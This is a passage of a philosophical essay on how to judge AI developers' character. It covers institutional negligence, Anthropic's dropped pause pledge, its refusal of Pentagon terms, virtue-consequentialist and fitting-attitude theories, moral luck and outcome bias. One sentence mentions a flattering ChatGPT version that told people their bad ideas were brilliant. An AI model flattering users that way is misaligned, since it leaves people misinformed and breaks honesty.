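Anita Konzelmann Ziv (2012), in *Institutional virtue*, is sceptical for a different reason. Institutions, unlike people, exist to carry out a task, so they don't earn the credit that people do for doing their duty. A court that guards against prejudice, for example, is only doing what makes it a court. She concludes that an institution shows real virtue only when it goes beyond its duty, and that this depends on the personal qualities of its members. The Fukushima fire brigade could not have bravely faced radioactive contamination after the 2011 nuclear accident if individual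 firefighters had been unwilling to.

Her standard seems too high for ordinary virtues. We call people honest for not lying, although not lying is merely a duty. But she is probably right about large sacrifices. If a developer gave up a year's lead over its rivals when no law required it to, particular people would have had to argue for that and perhaps risk their jobs. The company's willingness could disappear when they left. This is one reason to notice when such people resign, as Jan Leike did in May 2024. He had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

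### Negligence as a fault of character

An AI developer's worst failures may be ones that nobody intended. Lawyers distinguish a reckless agent, who knew about a danger and went ahead, from a negligent one, who didn't know but should have. In *The moral status of institutional negligence* (2025), Mukherji follows the philosopher Seana Shiffrin in arguing that negligent agents can fairly be blamed for overlooking a danger, because of their earlier fault in having become the kind of agent who doesn't think about such things.

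Nobody fully chooses their own character, which often gives individuals an excuse. Mukherji argues that powerful institutions have much less of an excuse because they can pay people to look for dangers, spread the cost of precautions widely, and redesign themselves more easily than a person can. She proposes asking whether a "reasonably virtuous institution" would have foreseen the problem and could have prevented it. Suppose a company sells a self-driving car that can't detect a certain obstacle, and its engineers had been unsure whether they could safely report the defect because fixing it would delay the launch. Even if no manager knew of the defect, the company is to blame for a culture in which managers were unlikely to hear of it.

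Mukherji thinks someone can be guilty even if no one is hurt. She cites William Clifford's story of a shipowner who convinces himself that a decrepit ship is safe. Clifford considers him equally guilty whether the ship sinks or arrives.

A repeated failure is better evidence of character than a single one. Mukherji's main example is the International Monetary Fund, which in the 1980s made Ghana stop subsidising its rice farmers as a condition of a loan. By her account this destroyed a productive industry, and the fund made similar demands in 2005 with the same result. Her test is open to prejudice, because someone who already distrusts an institution will imagine a more demanding ideal. But an investigator can use it to decide what to look for, such as internal warnings and what happened to the people who gave them.

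### What outsiders can see

Outsiders rarely see those things. Collins warns that companies regularly engage in window dressing and that judging their character often takes deep inside knowledge. People with that knowledge may not be free to share it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been making departing employees promise never to criticise the company, or else lose shares they had already earned.

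Sam Altman said that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, that he was embarrassed by it, and that the company had never carried it out. OpenAI soon released former staff from their promises, but only after the story came out, and Vox also found Altman's signature on documents giving the company power over former employees' shares. Even if senior people had merely overlooked a lawyers' clause and quickly put it right, OpenAI would still fail Mukherji's test, since a reasonably virtuous company would know how it was silencing its critics. Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements, and dropped them that July, also after public criticism.

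For outsiders, the best evidence of a company's character is what it does when good behaviour is against its interests. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers are sincere about safety, and that 90 per cent of the sincere ones and 80 per cent of the others would publish a safety policy. Publishing one then raises the chance that a developer is sincere from 50 to only 53 per cent. Now suppose that a developer would lose its lead by keeping a certain promise, and that 50 per cent of sincere developers and 10 per cent of the others would keep it anyway. Keeping the promise raises the chance of sincerity from 50 to 83 per cent, while breaking it lowers the chance to 36 per cent. A broken promise is therefore far from conclusive, because many sincere developers would have broken it too.

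### The pledges to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause is the best-documented test of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. In an early version, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the original as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

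Anthropic removed this language on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that some of the strictest safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, but says they are not "hard commitments". In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification doesn't restore any of the pledge.

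In its announcement of the new policy (2026), Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Tests of dangerous abilities often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. And some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining those safeguards loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

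Critics call Anthropic untrustworthy mainly because, in their view, it took credit for a promise while it was easy to keep and withdrew it before keeping it became difficult. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such commitment from an AI developer worthless.

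Anthropic's defenders answer that the promise always had conditions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in the personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones. Williams and Freund trace how that warning broadened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

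Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that the policy was clearly presented as unconditional, and that if Anthropic had meant "only if others do the same" it could have said so. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct the impression.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, leaving the promise in place would have meant either breaking it later or using the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk. They would rather a company admit its limits.

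That is a good reason to prefer an honest revision to a false promise, but it doesn't excuse the earlier lack of clarity. Competition wasn't new, either. A promise to pause is valuable mainly because it holds when rivals press ahead, and the 2023 exception shows that Anthropic had already considered what dangerous competitors might do. The rewritten policy could reflect what Kaeslin calls weakness of will, meaning that the company kept its aim but gave in to pressure, or it could reflect a sincere conclusion that pausing alone would do no good.

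A smaller change is harder to explain by the need for collective action. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its next security standard no longer had to protect against "sophisticated insiders", such as skilled employees trying to steal a model, and that same month it put the standard into effect for the first time. Anthropic called the revision minor and published the altered text, which is evidence of candour. But a sceptic would expect a company to loosen a standard just before having to meet it.

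Other developers have done similar things. Axios reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, which the panel called "moving the goalposts". OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred further development of any model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. In April 2025 the company added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections, but promised to announce any such change and to remain more careful than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted some protections might depend on what other companies did, since the protections would do little good if only one company used them. Meta said the same month that it would stop developing any model that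 posed a critical risk the company could not reduce.

When four companies with different founders and owners retreat in the same direction, the pressure they share explains more than a separate vice in each. That pressure doesn't excuse them, but it does make the retreat alone weak evidence of which company is more trustworthy. Differences in how openly each one retreated, and in what it offered instead, are better evidence.

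### Refusing the Pentagon

Two days after it dropped the pause pledge, Anthropic kept a different commitment even though doing so hurt the company considerably. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February Dario Amodei said that the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the demand. He argued that such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement.

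The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, claiming the government was retaliating against it for its speech. The government argued that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

Anthropic's critics can also read the refusal as a vice. It may be arrogant for a private supplier to decide which lawful orders an elected government can carry out with its product. The refusal may also have been partly strategic, because it pleased many employees and customers. It was also narrow, since Anthropic was willing to supply the military for nearly everything else. Tegmark told Axios that Anthropic and other AI companies that once broadly prohibited military work had changed a great deal.

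Even so, the episode is stronger evidence than a published policy. A company interested only in money would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, or at least agreed to some vague wording once the government threatened it.

Google faced a similar choice and decided the opposite. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together to protect people. A critic will say that Google made the promises to calm its staff and dropped them when military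 work became attractive. But someone can also sincerely come to believe that a total ban would leave democracies worse defended, and Anthropic accepts much of that argument whenever it supplies the military.

In one week, Anthropic withdrew a promise that was hard to keep and refused the Pentagon. So it has no general tendency to keep such promises, but it doesn't always give way under pressure either. It may have narrower traits, such as being firm about how customers use its models and flexible about how fast it builds them. Baddorf and McKay point out that people's traits are also often narrower than we assume.

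"Untrustworthy" is therefore too broad a charge. The record gives outsiders good reason to doubt that Anthropic, or any of the other three developers, would slow down alone because it had once promised to. They have less reason to expect Anthropic to abandon its limits on military use. Anthropic has already kept those limits under a serious threat, but it never reached the point at which its pause pledge would have required it to stop.

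## Is good character just a tendency to do good?

Anthropic was firm when the Pentagon threatened it, but people who accept this can still disagree about whether such firmness is a virtue. One way to settle the matter is to judge this kind of firmness by its effects. It would then be a virtue if companies that resist governments over the use of their products generally leave people better off, and a vice if they generally leave people worse off.

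Virtue consequentialism is the view that a trait is a virtue because it has good effects. If this view is right, nobody can judge a developer's character without relying on some belief about its effects, much as nobody can call a knife good without some belief about how well it cuts.

### Driver's definition

The best-known version of this view is in the philosopher Julia Driver's *Uneasy Virtue* (2001). Driver defines a virtue as any "character trait that produces more good (in the actual world) than not systematically". A vice is a trait that systematically does more harm than good. Driver uses "good" to mean, roughly, that the members of a society flourish.

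"Systematically" excludes traits that do good only by fluke. A virtue can still occasionally do harm, and it doesn't have to do as much good as possible. Hartman and Bronson argue in *Consequentialism and Virtue* that, on the most plausible reading, acting on the trait does more good than harm on average. If the total good mattered instead, wit might be a better virtue than justice merely because people have more occasions to be witty.

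The average covers everyone who has the trait. Suppose four developers each publish a major piece of safety research. Three of the papers prevent 10 accidents each, and the fourth causes 6 because criminals misuse it. Together the papers prevent a net 24 accidents, an average of 6 each. Openness is therefore a virtue, even in the developer whose own paper did harm.

Even if Driver is right, someone rating OpenAI's candour would need to know what candour generally does, not whether the world is better off because OpenAI exists. A candid developer can also do harm overall for reasons unrelated to its candour, such as what it builds.

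In practice, though, it may be hard to separate a trait's effects from one company's record. Hartman and Bronson note that if only one agent has a certain kind of trait, only that agent's results can be counted. Few companies train the most capable models, and being "firm about military use but flexible about speed" may describe only one of them. A broader trait, such as keeping costly promises, would let us use evidence from banks and airlines, but we may not learn much about AI from it.

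"In the actual world" means that Driver counts what really happens, including in the long term, and not what the agent expected or what would have happened had things gone slightly differently. A developer that sincerely expects its habits to do good gets no credit if habits of that kind do harm. Driver accepts this sort of luck as a "fact of life".

Driver also makes virtue relative to context. She thinks chastity was once a virtue because unchaste women faced disaster, and that it stopped being one when birth control and paternity tests removed most of the danger. Facebook once told its engineers to "move fast and break things". On her view, that attitude could have been a virtue at a small social network but a vice at a laboratory building systems that might do irreversible harm.

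Driver reserves virtue for creatures with minds, which may exclude companies. But Hartman and Bronson point out that her theory gives this restriction little support. If a trait's moral value lies wholly in its external effects, it is unclear why the trait must be psychological. Someone who accepts the basic idea could therefore apply it to a company's procedures.

It may still be hard to know which effects to attribute to a trait. O'Neill (2004) argues in *Consequences for Non-consequentialists* that Driver's view requires some form of realism about traits, on which caution is more than a label observers apply. When a developer delays a launch, an observer has to know whether caution or a chip shortage caused the delay before crediting caution with the results.

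### Useful cruelty and lucky malice

Driver tests her own theory on an imaginary species, the Mutors, whose children live twice as long if somebody beats them when they are exactly 5.57 years old. A few Mutors have an intense desire to beat children of that age. They do it purely for pleasure and don't care about the benefit. Under Driver's theory, this desire is a virtue because it systematically does more good than harm.

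Driver admits that this sounds wrong, but thinks our reaction comes from living among humans, where a taste for beating children does terrible harm. She compares the beaters to a doctor who vaccinates children only for the money. Parents will still choose that doctor if the injections are good. Hartman (2015) replies in *Utilitarian Moral Virtue, Admiration, and Luck* that this shows only that the doctor's trait is useful. A pleasant smell that calmed every quarrel would be useful too, but not even Driver calls that a moral virtue.

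Hartman's reply seems right, and the distinction matters for companies. A developer might keep a dangerous model secret only to sell it later at a higher price. The public would then have reason to be glad of the developer's greed without having reason to admire it.

Luck causes a different problem for Driver's definition. The philosopher Ben Bradley imagines a man called Lucky, who is the only malicious person in his world and never manages to hurt anyone. He sneezes whenever he tries to insult people, and birds fly into the path of his bullets. Since malice does no harm in that world, the definition implies that it is not a vice there.

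Bradley's solution is to count what a trait would do in nearby possible worlds, meaning the ways things could easily have gone. In most of those worlds, Lucky's bullets hit people. Hartman and Bronson accept this amendment, and it greatly improves the theory as a way of judging AI developers. Near misses now count against a trait even if nobody gets hurt, so someone who fears a catastrophe doesn't have to wait for one before calling a developer reckless. But the amendment doesn't help with the Mutors, because beating their children lengthens lives in the nearby worlds as well.

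Bradley also argues that whether a trait is a virtue depends on how its results compare with those of the alternatives. He describes Horribleland, where earthquakes, floods and monsters cause such constant suffering that even the kindest inhabitant can only reduce it slightly. If a virtue had to produce more good than bad, nobody there would have one. On his view, compassion is still a virtue there if it has better results than alternatives such as indifference or cruelty.

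Hartman and Bronson find this change unnecessary. Driver can count preventing suffering as a good result, which would make compassion a virtue in Horribleland after all. If compassion caused more suffering than it prevented even there, they would accept that Horribleland has no virtues, because many philosophers think virtue requires somewhat favorable circumstances. They allow that there may be other reasons to compare traits, such as to stop every slightly useful habit from counting as a virtue.

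A critic who believes that every leading developer makes disaster more likely sees the industry as something like Horribleland. Such a critic could agree that caution is better than recklessness and still deny that a cautious developer has done more good than harm. On Bradley's version, caution would be a virtue if recklessness were the only alternative, but it might not be if the comparison also included refusing to build the technology.

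Bradley also discusses a diplomat whose honesty does harm, although honesty does good in most people. He would say that her honesty is a virtue when we consider honesty in general and a vice when we consider hers alone. Hartman and Bronson reject this double verdict as foreign to the ordinary idea of virtue. They would rather treat diplomacy as a separate context, or say that the good honesty does elsewhere outweighs the harm. On their view, a developer's honesty would also not be both a virtue and a vice merely because it had different results from everyone else's.

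### What most people count as virtue

Philosophers on both sides claim that ordinary people agree with them. In four experiments, Feltz and Cokely (2013), in *Virtue or consequences*, tested whether people without philosophical training judge virtue by internal factors, such as the agent's motives, or by external ones, such as results. Neither kind of factor could explain the judgments alone, but Feltz and Cokely concluded that external factors were "vastly more important".

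*Virtue in Business* (Cokely and Feltz, 2011), an earlier paper by the same researchers, seems to point the other way. It reports four experiments about business practices such as managing hospitals and investigating medical errors. Overall, people judged acts done only from virtue more praiseworthy than acts done only to get the best results or to follow the correct moral rule. They also associated acting from virtue with more trustworthy leaders. This preference for virtue applied to organisations as well as individuals.

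These findings are compatible, since people may recognise a virtue largely by the good it does and still distrust anyone who cares only about results. The business result is also partly expected, because saying that someone acted "from virtue" already praises them.

People don't treat all virtues alike. *When a virtue is not a virtue* (Piazza, Goodwin and colleagues, 2014) found that kindness made even a terrorist seem morally better, whereas dedication made the terrorist seem worse. This may explain why Newport was unmoved to hear that Anthropic "is trying its best". Saying that someone works hard at a project is praise only to people who think the project is right.

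Surveys like these are evidence about what people mean by "virtue", but they can't show which traits deserve admiration. Most people might be giving too much weight to luck.

### Caring about the right things

*Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (Hurka, 2010) offers an alternative that defines virtue as a fitting attitude to good and evil. Consequences still matter, but they aren't part of the definition. If another person's pleasure is good, it is virtuous to want it and be glad of it. If their pain is bad, it is virtuous to want it to stop, and vicious to enjoy it or not to care. The Mutor beaters are therefore vicious even if the beatings make the children live longer.

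Hurka uses two prosecutors to show how judging a motive differs from judging an act. One prosecutes a guilty person out of spite, which protects the public. The other prosecutes an innocent person out of concern for the public, because there is good evidence that the person is guilty. If rightness depends on results, the spiteful prosecutor acts rightly from a bad motive and the well-meaning one acts wrongly from a good motive.

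Good motives and good results still tend to go together, and Hurka can explain why without defining either virtue or right action in terms of the other. Both are connected to what is good, since a virtuous person wants good results and a right act brings them about. Similarly, smokers may drink more than other people because a fondness for parties leads to both habits, even if smoking doesn't cause drinking.

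The attitude must also be in proportion, so an ideally virtuous agent cares ten times as much about a benefit that is ten times as great. Hurka considers someone who cares 30 per cent more about their own good than about other people's. A developer with this bias would take 9 units of benefit for itself rather than give 10 to the public, because it would value its own 9 as if they were 11.7. But it would give up 7 units so that the public could have 10, because it would value those 7 at only 9.1. Hurka assumes that a bias this slight falls short of virtue without being a vice. A developer that risked thousands of lives to launch a month earlier would show a far larger bias.

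In *Vices as Higher-level Evils* (2001), Hurka distinguishes pure vices, such as malice, from vices of indifference, such as callousness, and vices of disproportion, such as selfishness. The distinction is useful for judging AI developers because few critics think they want to hurt people. Critics instead accuse them of caring too little about the danger or too much about winning.

A developer can't escape such a charge merely by not knowing about the danger. Hurka says someone who cares about another person's pain will look out for signs of it. A prosecutor who never does the simple work that would prove the defendant innocent shows a lack of concern. So does a developer that never investigates how rivals or criminals might use its research. On Hurka's view, its ignorance reveals its character even if no harm follows.

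Immanuel Kant separated character from results more sharply. He held that a virtuous person does their duty out of respect for the moral law. In 1785 he wrote that a good will would shine like a jewel even if it achieved nothing. He meant a will that uses every means in its power, not a mere wish. A developer that hopes its models are safe but spends almost nothing on testing them does not have a good will in this sense.

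Driver's best reply to such demanding accounts is the example of Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery out of sympathy, although he believes he has a duty not to. Driver can easily call Huck's sympathy a virtue, which is much harder for a Kantian. Hurka can agree with Driver, though, because Huck wants something good.

Driver explains that, for Aristotle, virtuous people know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a firm character. They also need practical wisdom, the ability to decide rightly by weighing the facts and alternatives in a particular situation. Aristotle thought that naturally good qualities could do harm without it, and compared them to a powerful body that moves without sight and falls heavily. A sincere developer that has no idea how its rivals will react could do harm in roughly the same way.

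On this view, a virtuous developer must be good at foreseeing results, but it doesn't stop being virtuous every time a result is bad. Hartman and Bronson report that some modern Aristotelians, including Rosalind Hursthouse and Linda Zagzebski, think a virtue requires good consequences as well as good psychology. Perrine, in *Value Approaches to Virtue and Vice*, describes a more permissive hybrid, on which a trait can be a virtue either because it is good in itself or because it is useful.

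### What is an AI developer for?

The Aristotelian tradition also links virtue to purpose. A good knife cuts well because knives are for cutting. Collins applies this to companies and suggests that we identify a company's purpose by asking which human good it serves. A bank might serve people's autonomy by giving them financial security, and a school might serve knowledge. A company is vicious when it fails to promote the good it exists for.

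Collins uses the casino as an example. A casino might serve the human good of play by letting people take risks for fun, so casinos are not entirely evil. But a casino becomes vicious when it fosters addiction, because an addict is no longer playing. Critics can use this standard to make a more precise criticism than that the casino is greedy.

Collins doesn't let companies set their own standard. If a company's purpose were whatever it had chosen to pursue, the company could hardly fail to live up to it, and looking to that purpose for guidance would be circular. Requiring every company to have some social purpose would not help much, since a company could still choose almost anything.

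OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and xAI says it wants to understand the universe. On Collins's proposal, neither statement settles the company's purpose. Perhaps the purpose of a company that sells a chatbot is to serve human knowledge. If so, the flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 failed that purpose as well as embarrassing the company, because a chatbot that tells people their bad ideas are brilliant leaves them knowing less.

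The proposal works less well for AI developers than for casinos. The same model may teach children, write software and keep lonely people company, so it is hard to say which human good its maker exists to serve. Judging a company by its purpose also seems to miss some vices. A casino that ran enjoyable games but dumped sewage in a river would serve play well, but most people would still call it a bad company.

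Under Collins's standard, character still depends partly on effects. To know whether a casino has failed, we need to know what it does to people's opportunities for play, but we don't need to add up all its effects on jobs, crime and tax revenue.

### Good motives and wrong acts

Even someone who judges everything by its effects can judge an agent's motives separately from its acts. In *Motive Utilitarianism*, Adams (1976) explores the theory that the best motives are the most useful ones to have. He shows that these motives may not lead to the most useful acts.

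His example is Jack, an art lover on his first visit to the cathedral at Chartres. Jack wants to see everything, so he stays all day, misses dinner, drives for hours at night and has trouble finding a bed. He would have been happier if he had skipped the less interesting carvings and left earlier. But someone who cared enough about efficiency to leave at the perfect moment would probably have enjoyed the cathedral much less. Jack's enthusiasm is the best motive to have, although it makes him do some things that are wrong when judged strictly by their results.

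Motives have effects besides the acts they cause. A developer's strong commitment to openness may lead it to publish a paper it should have kept private. The same commitment may also encourage its engineers to admit mistakes, and so prevent more harm than the paper causes. The commitment would then be worth having even though the decision to publish was wrong.

Adams doubts that usefulness is all that matters in a motive. An industrialist's greed may occasionally do more good than kindness would, but it still seems the worse motive. One could reply by averaging the effects of greed over everyone who might have it, much as Driver does with traits. Adams points out that the average then depends on how we describe the motive. A single desire might be both a desire to protect one's spouse and a desire to protect a corrupt head of government, and those two kinds of desire have very different average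 effects.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks whether someone who acts wrongly from the best motives deserves blame. His character Clare loves her child, and gives him a small benefit when she could have given a stranger a much larger one. As a consequentialist, she believes she has acted wrongly. But she also believes it would be wrong to make herself stop loving her child, because such love does so much good overall. She concludes that in a case like hers "it is the act and not the agent that is immoral". Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing.

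Parfit then imagines that Clare saves her child's life and lets several strangers die. The world might have been better if she had never loved him. Clare can still answer that she had no reason to expect such an emergency and could not have stopped loving him in time. Parfit adds that people can't switch off their love whenever strangers' lives are at stake.

A motive's usefulness can't be the whole excuse, though. It might be wrong for a Mutor to lose the desire to beat children, since the beatings make the children live longer, yet we would hardly call the beater blameless. On Hurka's theory, Clare differs from the beater because her love aims at something good, even if she gives it too much weight, while the beater's desire aims at a child's pain.

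Clare's defence is also weaker for a company than for a parent. A developer can add an exception to its rules, which Parfit says isn't possible with parental love. If it usually publishes everything but learns that one paper would help people build biological weapons, it can withhold that paper and keep the general policy. It might claim blameless wrongdoing for publishing it if the danger was unforeseeable, or if any exception would soon have destroyed its openness, but not merely because openness is usually good.

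### The same openness in two worlds

Corvane, a hypothetical AI developer, publishes all its safety research. It believes it owes this to the public, and it has carefully studied how rivals are likely to react. In a world called Calm, rivals read Corvane's papers, find the same faults in their own models and postpone their launches. In another, called Rush, rivals learn from the papers how to make their models reliable enough to sell sooner, and everybody speeds up. Corvane has the same staff, rules, reasons and evidence in both worlds.

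Real safety research can have either effect. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgments about which behaviour was better. The work was partly safety research, but the method later helped OpenAI make ChatGPT a successful product.

Driver judges openness by what it does on average. If other open developers have effects similar to Corvane's, she has to say that Corvane's openness is a virtue in Calm and a vice in Rush. If Corvane's papers are an exception, their results make little difference to her verdict.

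Once nearby worlds count, whether openness is a virtue in Rush depends on why it sped up the race there. If one engineer at a rival just happened to notice a commercial use for a method in an appendix, openness would slow the race in most nearby worlds and would be a virtue even in Rush. But if investors in Rush reliably punish any company that delays, openness would speed up the race in most nearby worlds too, and would still be a vice in Rush.

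Bradley's comparison could also support openness in Rush. Suppose openness brings dangerous launches forward by two months, but secrecy would make rivals suspicious and bring them forward by six. Openness is then better than secrecy, but it might still be worse than sharing the research only with governments, so the judgment depends on which alternatives we include.

Hurka and Kant would judge Corvane equally virtuous in both worlds because it has the same concern for other people and respect for its duty in each. Hurka can add that publishing was the wrong act in Rush. If Corvane had ignored obvious signs that its papers would speed up the race, he would criticise its character in both worlds, including the one where everything turned out well.

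Collins's standard might approve of Corvane's openness in both worlds for a different reason. If Corvane exists to serve human knowledge, publishing serves that purpose in Rush too, at least until the race causes a disaster that destroys more knowledge than the papers spread.

The table shows what each theory implies about Corvane's openness, and whether it allows character to vary while effects stay fixed, or the reverse.

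| Theory | Openness in Calm | Openness in Rush | Is character separable in meaning from effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's average effects | Virtue | Vice | No, but it depends on what openness generally does, not on Corvane's net effect |
| Effects in nearby worlds | Virtue, if Calm is typical | Virtue if Rush was a fluke, otherwise vice | Only from lucky or unlucky results |
| Bradley's comparison | Virtue if it beats the alternatives | Virtue if it beats the alternatives | No |
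| The most useful motives, as Adams describes them | Good, if the motive's total effects are best | Good only if its other benefits outweigh the faster race | No, but a good motive can lead to a wrong act |
| Hurka's fitting attitudes | Virtue | Virtue | Yes |
| Kant's good will | Virtue | Virtue | Yes |
| Aristotle's practical wisdom | Virtue | Virtue, unless the theory also requires success | Yes, except on versions that require success |
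| Collins's purpose standard | Virtue if it serves Corvane's purpose | Virtue if it still serves that purpose | Only from effects unrelated to the purpose |

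## Do bad results show that a developer behaved badly?

Corvane, the invented developer, behaves the same way in Calm and Rush. But if the faster race in Rush ended in a disaster, people there would be far angrier with Corvane than people in Calm would be.

They might think that causing a disaster makes a developer more blameworthy, however carefully it acted. Or they might take the disaster as evidence that Corvane was less careful than it seemed. If harm itself adds to blame, nobody can finish judging a developer's conduct until the results are known, so judging conduct does not mean something fully separate from judging impact. If harm is only evidence, the two judgments can still differ in meaning, and the important question is how much an accident reveals about the developer's care.

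### Two reckless drivers

Two drivers are reckless in the same way, but only one kills a pedestrian. Hartman uses this example, from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *In Defense of Moral Luck* to show a contradiction in common sense. Most people put more blame on the driver who killed someone. Most people also believe that nobody is to blame for what they can't control, and neither driver controlled whether a pedestrian was there.

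Moral luck occurs when praise or blame seems to depend on things outside a person's control. Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase, expected it to "suggest an oxymoron", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004). His main example was a lightly fictionalised Gauguin, who abandons his family to become a painter. Williams thought only success could justify this choice, and Gauguin couldn't know beforehand whether he would succeed.

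*Moral luck* (Nagel, 1976) also discusses negligence, which is closer to what critics usually allege against AI developers. In its example, two otherwise conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked. Both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. Similarly, two developers might leave the same hole in their security, and only one might have a model that finds it.

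Adam Smith thought that, strictly, people deserve praise or blame only for what they intend, although he noticed that our feelings don't follow this rule. Those who agree with Smith have to explain why it seems so wrong to treat the two drivers alike. One explanation is that the drivers are equally to blame for their driving, but the one who hit the pedestrian also owes the family an apology and compensation.

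An example from Williams supports this. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame him, but we would think badly of him if he felt no worse about it than a passer-by did. So a bad result can change what we expect of someone without adding to their guilt. It also gives them new choices, which we can judge too. A developer that hides an accident behaves worse than one that reports it, even if both were equally careless beforehand.

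Luck affects much more than results. Nagel distinguished luck in results from luck in circumstances, in character and in the earlier causes of what we do. Hartman describes two corrupt judges who would both take a bribe, but only one is ever offered a bribe. A developer with weak models may be like the judge who gets no offer. Its security may be terrible, but its models can't yet exploit it. If we ignore results because nobody controls them, it seems that to be consistent we must also ignore circumstances and character, which leaves little to blame anyone for.

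A conduct rating can avoid this problem by leaving out results for a better reason than lack of control. It grades choices, and a result comes too late to change what the choice was, whereas circumstances and character help to produce the choice. Someone who believes that harm increases blame can accept such a grade and add that it leaves out part of the blame.

### How much does an accident reveal?

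Suppose that in any year a careful developer has a 10 per cent chance of a serious incident and a careless one has a 30 per cent chance. An outsider thinks a certain developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If it then has an incident, the probability that it is careful is

0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.25.

The incident is evidence of carelessness, but one in four developers with such a record would be careful. The table repeats the calculation for a year without an incident and for catastrophes, which are ten times rarer in this example.

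| What happens in a year | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | Probability of being careful afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| No incident | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| A catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| No catastrophe | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.505 |

A year without a catastrophe therefore gives the outsider almost no evidence about whether the developer is careful. Ten such years in a row would raise the probability that it is careful only to about 0.55, and it would take 54 to reach 0.75. These figures also assume that the risk stays the same, although the models become more capable every year. A developer's record of never having caused a disaster is very weak evidence that it is careful about disasters.

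Public records of incidents can also mislead because companies choose what to report. Suppose careful developers report 90 per cent of their incidents and careless ones report 20 per cent. The chance of a reported incident in a year is then 9 per cent for a careful developer and 6 per cent for a careless one. A report would now *raise* the probability that the developer is careful, from 0.5 to 0.6.

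Results matter less once there is direct evidence of conduct. If a dashboard camera shows that a driver was doing twice the speed limit, the pedestrian's death adds nothing to what we know about the driving. The death might still show that the road was more dangerous than anyone had realised, which affects how people should drive there in future. But it would be unfair to judge the driver as if people already knew this before the accident.

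### Judging decisions by how they turn out

People find it hard to disregard a result even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to undergraduates and told them how each had turned out. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker, so they could learn nothing important about the decision from its result.

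Across five studies, students still rated the thinking as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, when things had turned out well. They were also more willing to let that person decide for them. Students who were asked whether outcomes should affect their ratings said no, but the outcomes influenced them anyway.

The first of these experiments had only 20 participants, each of whom judged cases with both good and bad outcomes. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people recruited online, after registering their plan in advance. They showed different outcomes to different people, which is closer to real life, where people see only one outcome of a decision. Outcomes again affected the ratings. Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, call the bias pervasive and note that other researchers have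 found it in judgments about ethics.

Joshua Knobe found an effect that doesn't involve luck. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), he asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman. Some participants read that a vice-president tells the chairman a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

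As Knobe later summarised the results, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally. A second pair of stories gave a similar result. On a scale from 0 to 6, people gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise. *Many Labs 2*, a 2018 project in which dozens of laboratories repeated earlier psychology experiments, found the same asymmetry.

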